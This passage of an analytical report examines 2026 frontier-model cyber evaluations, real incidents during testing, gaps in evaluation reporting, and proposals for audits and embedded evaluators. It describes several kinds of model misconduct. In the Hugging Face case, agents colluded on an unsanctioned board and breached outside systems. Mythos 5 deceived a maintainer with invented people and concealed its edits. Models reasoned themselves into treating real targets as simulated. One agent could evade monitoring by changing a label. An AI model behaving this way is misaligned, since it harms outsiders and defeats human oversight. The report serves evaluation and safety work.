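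Astra's greater ability probably also matters. An attack in AISI's simulation takes many steps, and models often ran out of turns while trying to create an account. If two models were equally willing to attack, the more capable one would reach the last stage more often, so some of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may reflect skill rather than willingness. That would make OpenAI's claim about alignment easier to defend, but it wouldn't make Astra any safer for open-source maintainers.

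AISI's other results in the card are more favourable. It found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, and very few in which Astra refused to help with such research. AISI and OpenAI thus disagree about a particular kind of misconduct, but not necessarily about the model overall.

### The changes to the system card

OpenAI changed its alignment chapter on 9 September, 19 days before AISI published its comparison with Sol. It added the general warning about an absence of failures and explained how individual tests relate to Astra's training. OpenAI built the test of blocked commands, and another in which the model runs into a warning or an access error, after training had ended, so Astra can't have practised on them. In the second test, Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

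The card also says that OpenAI developed the honeypot test after the attack on Hugging Face and didn't create training tasks specifically to help Astra pass it. It cautions that a zero attack rate against two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's simulations illustrate why that caution was needed.

OpenAI also revised its section on *metagaming*, its term for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It added examples and now stresses that it can measure such reasoning only when the model writes it down. It also removed a chart comparing its measures, saying it wanted to reduce confusion.

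OpenAI didn't withdraw the claim that Astra is better aligned. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Astra broke rules less often than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests and in simulated coding work. It doesn't support the headline's broader claim that Astra is "stronger at... staying within its authorized scope", at least for difficult cyber tasks with the classifiers off.

OpenAI's internal tests later found a related problem in another model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on staying within scope and authorisation, and on telling users accurately what it had done. Cancelling a release is expensive, so this is good evidence that OpenAI's conduct tests can produce unwelcome results and that the company sometimes acts on them.

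## Evidence from real systems: confirmed vulnerabilities and incidents

Simulations don't settle whether a model would do the same thing to real software and real people. Some direct evidence came in 2026 from flaws that models found in widely used programs and from attacks that models made on outsiders during tests. The main advantage of this evidence is that people with no stake in a model can confirm part of it. But nobody designed it as a sample, so it is much better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

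### Flaws that maintainers confirm

When the people who maintain a program's code accept a report of a security flaw and publish a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Maintainers have little reason to patch a flaw that doesn't exist, so a patch is very strong evidence that the flaw was real, and it hardly matters who reported it.

A patch is much weaker evidence for a developer's other claims. It doesn't show whether the model found the flaw without help, how many false reports it produced, or how much the search cost. Readers usually depend on the developer's own records for this information.

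When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to trusted organisations, under its Project Glasswing programme. The programme lets technology companies and infrastructure providers use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

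Anthropic reported "thousands" of flaws but could describe only a few when it announced them, because more than 99% had no patch yet. It could describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, because OpenBSD's developers had already fixed it.

Anthropic offered two partial checks. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This is encouraging, but Anthropic hired the reviewers, and the result applies to the other reports only if the 198 were typical. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of some unreleased findings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the document changes, so when Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that Anthropic had it in April, but not that it is correct.

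OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra is much smaller than "thousands". In its follow-up test on 20 recent browser flaws, Astra used two flaws that OpenAI says were previously unknown. Because the test has a stated size, this result is easier to interpret than a total reported without the number of attempts, which could reflect a very capable model or a very large search. A browser maker's fix could confirm that the two flaws were real and new, but checking whether Astra found them unaided would require OpenAI's records.

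Maintainers may find that few of the problems a model reports are real vulnerabilities. A reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's security blog gives an example, attributed to Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the data-transfer tool curl. According to the comment, Mythos reported five problems in curl's code library, of which one was a new vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. These figures are second-hand, and curl is a hard target because other AI tools had already searched it for months.

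### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, discusses whether Mythos was exceptional. He points to AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos, and to the security company AISLE's analysis of a smaller, cheaper model. He says the smaller model needs more scaffolding from the user but is just as good.

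The objection is that AISLE's exercise left out the hardest part, which is searching a whole program for a flaw when nearly all of the code is fine. AISLE instead gave small models the stretch of code that contained a flaw and asked what was wrong with it.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), and one has a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time when it sees that function, but it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. The model will look impressive if someone tests it only on the flawed function, but running it on the whole program will produce about 500 false alarms and, probably, one real one.

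AISLE's result still matters, because software could supply some of the missing guidance. A cheap model can examine every function, and a second program can test whether each reported flaw causes a real crash. If that second step works well, the 500 false alarms take up little more than computing time. Attackers could then get useful results without Mythos, and restricting access to it would achieve less than Anthropic hoped.

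The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different claims. AISLE's exercise is good evidence that small models understand some of these flaws, but weak evidence that they could have found them. A fair comparison would give both models the same unexamined programs and the same budget, then count the flaws maintainers confirm and the false reports. AISI's tests don't settle the question either, because two models could do equally well on its exercises and simulated networks but differ in what they find in real code.

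### An espionage report that outsiders couldn't check

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in an espionage campaign and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing they could check. It didn't name the victims or include *indicators of compromise*, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints the attackers used. Companies that describe an attack usually publish these so that other organisations can search their own records for the same intruder.

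The criticism is fair. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims, but it could have let an outside investigator see the evidence in confidence. Indicators could have shown that an attack took place and perhaps who was behind it, but they wouldn't have confirmed the 80–90% figure, because it comes from Claude's activity logs, which only Anthropic had.

The report is embarrassing for Anthropic but also advertises its product, so the company's interests don't help much in judging it. Anthropic's unflattering disclosure that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work makes the account more believable. It is reasonable to believe that the campaign happened and to treat the share of work done by AI as an unverified estimate.

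### The incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, two developers and AISI disclosed that models had attacked real organisations or people during cyber tests. The attacks were not part of the test plans, so they are evidence about containment (whether the people running a model can keep its actions within set limits) as well as capability.

| Incident | Who noticed it | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
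| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| Four breaches by Claude models | Anthropic, by searching old records | Anthropic, with a separate METR investigation agreed |
| Attacks from AISI's test network | AISI's security team | AISI and Anthropic, with a METR review planned |
| Breach of a website by an OpenAI model at Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |

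#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it during an internal cyber evaluation. This evidence is unusually good because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI named its agents as the cause, so there is little reason to suspect that an AI company invented it to look impressive.

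The first accounts were incomplete. In early August, The Indian Express reported that two experimental agents, powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and an undisclosed model, had exploited weaknesses in their testing environment and retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, each published a report. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also thought the agents' actions were aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers.

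METR's report covers the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The outside investigators could draw their own conclusions, but they relied on records that OpenAI controlled. Their conclusion about the agents' motive is less certain than the rest because it depends on what the agents wrote about themselves.

Most of the tests described so far run one agent at a time, so they can't show how a large group will behave. The 700 attackers shared a message board, where one agent's idea could spread to the rest, so the attack is better counted as one event than as 700 separate pieces of evidence. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls the attack an early example of strong capabilities and loss of control making each other more dangerous.

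#### Anthropic's four breaches

Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth case from January. One outside partner had built all the evaluations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

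The models reacted to the real internet in quite different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model first decided that it was on a copy of the whole internet. It later realised that this was wrong and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record, it usually carried on, so the good ending may have been luck.
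- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it found that it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

Irregular's incident was similar. OpenAI says that a misconfiguration gave its models internet access in tests meant to be offline, and that the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. One model then broke into the real website through what appeared to be a basic weakness. Irregular has told OpenAI of related incidents with other labs' models in the same environment, so it may well be the partner that Anthropic doesn't name. If so, most of these breaches came from a single faulty set-up.

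The breaches are more informative about models' conduct than about their capabilities. They show that a model can get into a poorly protected system on the real internet, which AISI's results on weakly defended ranges already suggested. But Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the target was real and no solution within the exercise's limits.

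METR has broad access for its own investigation. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

#### AISI's own incident

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and the team stopped all the runs within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

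AISI ran two cyber ranges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

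Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were bad, or 21%, with an exact 95% interval of 10% to 36%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Sol's single bad run also involved an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. If the first agent had left nothing behind, there might have been fewer than ten bad runs.

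Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that Claude never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents in the four breaches it covered. Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test. Anthropic stated clearly that the assessment left out the AISI case, but someone who read only that document would get too favourable a picture of the model.

AISI's set-up contributed to the result. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that weren't, but didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.

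*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the objection that it is unsurprising when a model told to hack does so. This explains some of the behaviour, such as probing outside services, but does not explain well the invention of people to deceive a stranger. Some agents also went out of bounds even when they had correct instructions for solving the task.

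### Did the models think it was real?

The previous section left open whether Astra attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations because it had recognised that it was in a simulation. The real incidents can help examine this question because the targets were real, but the models often described them as simulated.

In July, Anthropic took those statements largely at face value. It described the breaches as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

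Experiments changed Anthropic's mind. It re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking at about the same rate until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the history. They were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system, so the evidence was clear enough to the same model when it had no task to finish.

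AISI recreated its own incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and that the rate of attacks didn't fall.

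According to the same article, none of Mythos 5's invalid arguments led it to conclude that a target was real. An honest but careless reasoner would make mistakes in both directions, so errors that always permit the model to continue suggest that the task is shaping its reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it suspects it is in one. That makes AISI's 29.2% for Astra harder to dismiss, although the figure isn't a forecast of real use and the researchers found the problem most prominent in Mythos 5.

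Newer Claude models seem to do better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Across Anthropic's wider set of recreated incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did such things about 30% of the time. Anthropic's separate analysis of the AISI incident, as Kumari reports, replayed the record from one particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0–13%. (The 83% isn't the model's overall rate of attack, because most of its runs may never have reached such a point.)

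XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. But in its September simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These results are consistent with models that would behave well on real systems, but also with models that are good at finding a reason to continue.

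### What the incidents can't show

Most incident reports don't give a denominator, the number of occasions on which the same thing could have happened. Anthropic's do, but the rate depends heavily on which records are counted. Anthropic found the first three breaches by searching about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. The breaches involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. After the fourth breach turned up, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of many kinds. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, whereas AISI's rate was one in 12.

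None of these figures measures how often models attack outsiders. In many of the 481 million records, the model had no internet access or was doing something unrelated to hacking. AISI's 122 runs combined open internet access, missing filters and a very hard task, sometimes with a faulty prompt. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a capable model had a hard cyber task, a way to reach systems outside the test environment and no easy solution, but nobody has published that number.

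The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed the January breach. In the larger search, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that misses a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time (0.667⁴). AISI's discovery also depended partly on chance, since its alert came from general network monitoring. An agent that had stayed off the anonymity network might have gone unnoticed for longer.

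The organisations involved also had considerable control over what the public learned and when. Hugging Face would have announced its breach whatever OpenAI did, but Anthropic discovered the January breach in August, while collecting records to show METR. Preparing for an outside investigation thus helped to uncover an incident, which is a good argument for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised.

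Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe of the incidents involving AISI and Hugging Face. AISI doesn't sell models and had to admit to poor monitoring, and GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. The suspicion is more reasonable for Anthropic's breaches, which outsiders know about mainly from Anthropic. But Anthropic has published the full record of the Mythos 5 run and notified the affected organisations, which could contradict its account.

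A more common objection is that the conditions were very different from ordinary use, because the models had been told to attack something and their cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic calculates that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

However, the conditions were quite normal for developers and evaluators, who regularly run models without safeguards, so the incidents are direct evidence about the risk from that work. They also show that monitoring a model's reasoning after the event can fail. A new monitor of this kind that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

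Short tests before release may be unable to reveal some of these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The runs in Anthropic's four breaches each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a single run could have outlasted such a review.

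### How AISI changed its tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it has made three changes with help from the NCSC and can resume most of the work. It has tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor runs as they happen, and changed how it designs evaluations and the environments they run in.

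The monitoring addresses the most obvious failure, since there was no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions in July. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warns in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough. In its August report, AISI also promised to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. This should improve both the results and the security, since an impossible task can undermine both.

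Limiting internet access is the change with the clearest drawback, because it makes the tests less realistic and may hide some of a model's ability. The effect probably varies by model. The Astra models built or repaired their own tools when they solved Zero Energy offline, but a weaker model might fail without something it could easily have downloaded. Offline tests could therefore exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. They also make it harder to compare new results with those from before July, when internet access was standard.

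Evaluators can replace the internet with an imitation, as AISI did for its supply-chain simulations. But any flaw in the imitation gives the model a reason to treat everything in it as fake, and the evidence from Mythos 5 suggests that some models will use any such reason they can find. An offline test also couldn't have produced the July incident, which revealed behaviour that AISI says it hadn't anticipated. This doesn't justify exposing strangers to the risk again, but evaluators will now have to look for such behaviour deliberately.

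A compromise is to let agents reach only part of the internet. AISI said in August that it was building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and that it would require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. A list of approved sites won't be enough, because GitHub is one of the most useful places to find security tools and also where Mythos 5 approached the maintainer. The controls would have to let an agent download from a site without letting it post there.

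## Surveys of published reports, and the terms on which outsiders get access

A reader can weigh a test result only if the tester publishes the details that affect it, such as the token budget, the harness and whether the safeguards were on. Several groups of researchers have counted how often testers do this, and all found large gaps. Some of the most striking figures, though, partly reflect how the researchers gathered their data.

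### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards is a public database of AI test results. It collects scores from leaderboards, evaluation software and outside contributors, and records who ran each test and with which settings. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation Cards* that it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in June 2026. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring method, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The other 3.5% had complete details, a share given as about 3% in *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide by the group behind the database, the EvalEval Coalition.

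The standard for "complete" is lenient, and a record can meet it without stating the prompt. For an ordinary benchmark, the record needs only the temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and the maximum answer length. For a test of an agent, it also needs the evaluation plan and limits, which no agentic result in the database included.

Developers produced only 8% of the results on a later version of the project's home page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, and outsiders produced the other 92%. This is probably because a single leaderboard can test hundreds of models, while a developer publishes a few dozen scores for its own. The 8% therefore doesn't describe what a reader sees at a launch. For GPT-5, the developer's share was 13%. For agentic benchmarks in general, the developer was the only source 15.1% of the time, compared with 0.8%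 for safety benchmarks.

The more serious problem is that developers and outsiders rarely report results for the same model on the same test. Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so nobody can check those scores against another party's.

Where developers and outsiders both reported results, developers documented less. In 180 such pairings, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers' records contained 0.0%. I suspect the exact zero is partly due to the import process, because developers often put settings in footnotes and appendices that a program copying scores from a table would miss. EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* calls each undisclosed detail a claim "deliberately not made", which is too strong if some of the details exist but are missing from the database.

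The share of complete records has since risen to about 22%, though testers may not have become more open. The database grew from 50,461 groups to 134,652 over the same period. If the old records didn't change, about a third of the new ones must be complete, ten times the earlier rate. A few large, well-documented contributions could have caused the rise, or a change in which settings a record needs to count as complete. EvalEval Coalition doesn't explain the rise on the page.

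Ghosh and colleagues compared scores in 181 groups with results from more than one organisation, and 51.9% differed by more than their 5% threshold. This may not conflict with Epoch AI's finding that developers' GPQA scores closely matched its own, because Epoch AI set out to run the same test on the same model. The database used by Ghosh and colleagues matches results by name, and its software identified the benchmark correctly only 77.4% of the time in a manual check. Llama 3.2, for example, has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on one benchmark, but it comes in several sizes, so the two testers may have run different models.

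The project also found that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation it looks for. Much of that documentation comes from descriptive cards generated by a separate project, Auto-BenchmarkCards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card had 93% of the documentation and those without one had 11%. Since most benchmarks have no card, the median mainly reflects the missing cards and is weak evidence of how well the benchmarks' creators documented their work.

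### The STREAM comparison

Reading a small number of reports closely avoids the problems of automatic collection. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) closely read the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write, and showed their assessments to the companies before finalising them.

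Of the 23 criteria in the survey's summary, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's danger.

Most individual tests fell well short of the best practice across the three reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google met at most 5 of 19. For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but omitted human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but omitted confidence intervals.

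Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which shows progress but not danger. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and came close on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had faced a harder version, so the comparison flatters the model.)

o3's virology results show how much a test's format can matter. In OpenAI's o3 report, models picked a single answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. Still, readers of the o3 report would have missed the improvement that the harder version showed.

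Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but they didn't measure the change. The GPT-6 Astra card is better than earlier reports in at least one respect, because OpenAI gives the threshold for the High level beside each of its four biology scores. Readers can compare each score with its threshold, but they still can't tell which combination of results would have produced a lower rating.

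Progress on weapons-related tests may not extend to other subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines 186 reports by developers and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It describes developers' reporting as sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as environmental impact.

### What outside testers leave out

Outsiders' reports have gaps too, especially about the testers themselves. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report include an "audit card" with six kinds of information:

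- who the testers are
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between October 2023 and February 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and 0.15 for their selection and payment. The seven reports in the sample by Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute all scored 0 on selection and payment.

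A zero means only that the report omits the information. A government institute, for example, may think its funding is too obvious to mention. The scores also don't measure how well anyone ran a test. But readers rely on these reports because outsiders wrote them, and the missing information would show how independent those outsiders were. Government evaluators have begun to write their own guidance. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by an international network of public bodies, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust their results.

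### Two outside tests of Astra

Seven conditions largely determine how much weight an outside test deserves. The table applies them to two tests of GPT-6 Astra: AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, and Gray Swan's test of malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads.

| Condition | AISI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | AISI, which had a language model write the scenarios | Gray Swan, from attacks collected in its own arena up to April 2026 |
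| Who paid | The British government funds AISI | Presumably OpenAI, since Gray Swan tests models for developers as a business |
| Time allowed | Up to 200 turns per run; staff time unclear | 15 attempts per scenario; staff time unclear |
| Version supplied | Pre-release | Unclear how close to the released version |
| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | On |
| Access to the model's reasoning | Yes | Unclear, but less important for this test |
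| Right to publish without approval | Unclear, though AISI did publish an unwelcome result | Unclear; the result appeared in OpenAI's system card |

AISI's test does better on most of these conditions. Its access to Astra's reasoning was important because AISI couldn't otherwise have known how often the model suspected a simulation. AISI also published an attack rate more than twice the one in OpenAI's card, which it would have been less likely to do if OpenAI could easily silence it.

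But public funding doesn't make AISI fully independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could give it less time with the next model or a worse version of it, and the public might never find out.

Gray Swan chose the attacks, which is a strength of the evaluation, and OpenAI published an unflattering 8.5% attack success rate. But readers can't tell whether Gray Swan was free to publish a higher figure on its own, which is the main question about this evaluation. This uncertainty is common because, according to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts.

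A tester's time limit, payment and right to publish matter most when the tester reports finding no way to break a safeguard, because outsiders can't check that result the way they can check a confirmed break.

### Audits with levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to examine an AI developer's whole company as well as its models. In their proposal, auditors would use confidential information to check the developer's safety and security claims, including those about how it protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how its managers make safety decisions. They argue that publishing more information can't replace such audits, because some of the details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them.

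They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first examples. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information, less reliance on what the company tells the auditor, and a broader look at the organisation. Only a Level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, and Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

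Reporting confidence as a level is useful because "an independent party reviewed our safeguards" could describe an afternoon with a slide deck or months of access to internal systems. Readers could see from the level which was closer to the truth. The levels would work only if auditors applied them strictly, because companies would want to advertise the highest one they could get.

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing, with governments setting standards and punishing negligence. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that a mostly private system would avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. Their employers could gain if the argument succeeds, though that doesn't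 make it wrong.

The main danger is that auditors come to depend on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent catastrophic frauds, as warnings from financial auditing. The danger could be worse in AI, which has only a handful of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues propose remedies that include publishing financial ties, standardizing contract terms, and creating a body to audit the auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit, a problem that remains unsolved.

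### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded assessment* gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and usually has them work in the developer's office. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some risks are hard to assess any other way because they depend on the company's own systems and habits.

Their best example comes from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an agent could escape it by changing a single setting that altered the label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester with access only to the model could not have found it.

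METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how limited an embedded assessor's access can be. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation. Because METR and Redwood disclosed these limits, readers can weigh their report more easily than one that is only described as independent.

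Charnock and colleagues recommend a much stronger arrangement. Evaluators would stay at the developer continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They would begin by assessing how the developer monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and how well aligned its models are. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the developer didn't fix would go to its board and, in time, to a government body.

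In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access. He promised the team desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's.

Amodei would let Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. These rules could conflict over commercially sensitive material. A finding that a product's monitoring doesn't work, for example, is both unfavourable and bad for sales. It would help if the evaluators, not Anthropic, had the final say on which rule applied.

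Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block a report but not hide that an assessment had taken place. They worry that announcing an assessment without a report could falsely reassure people. But readers who know about the clause should become less confident in the safeguard when no report appears. The expert red team in the earlier illustration finds a break in 80% of weak safeguards and reports one in 2% of strong ones. If the developer blocks every report of a break and publishes every clean one, an announced assessment with no report lowers a reader's belief that the safeguard is strong from 50% to about 2%, just as a published break would. A report might also be missing because of delays or security concerns, so the actual drop should be smaller. This reasoning requires the assessment to be announced before its results are known. Otherwise the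 developer can commission several assessments and mention only the ones that went well.

### Objections to deep access

The obvious objection to embedded assessments is that evaluators would see valuable secrets, some by accident, and could take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the developer doesn't have to send access credentials over the internet to an organisation that may have weaker security. The developer can supply the laptops, log what evaluators do and check what leaves the building. It can also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor, a restriction its own employees may not face. This is a good reply, since banks and nuclear plants already host inspectors under similar rules.

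Developers may also fear what the evaluators will find. A written finding can become evidence in court. A judge ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Agreed procedures for redacting reports and handling legal demands reduce this risk, but Charnock and colleagues accept that some of it has to remain, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would be worthless. While assessments are voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on risks that its less open competitors avoid, which is one of the better arguments for making assessments compulsory.

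Assessments also take time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits far outweigh this burden, noting that preventing even one major incident could save a lot of work. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack caused great cost and delay to its research. The argument is persuasive for the largest developers, but much less so for a small company whose models pose less risk.

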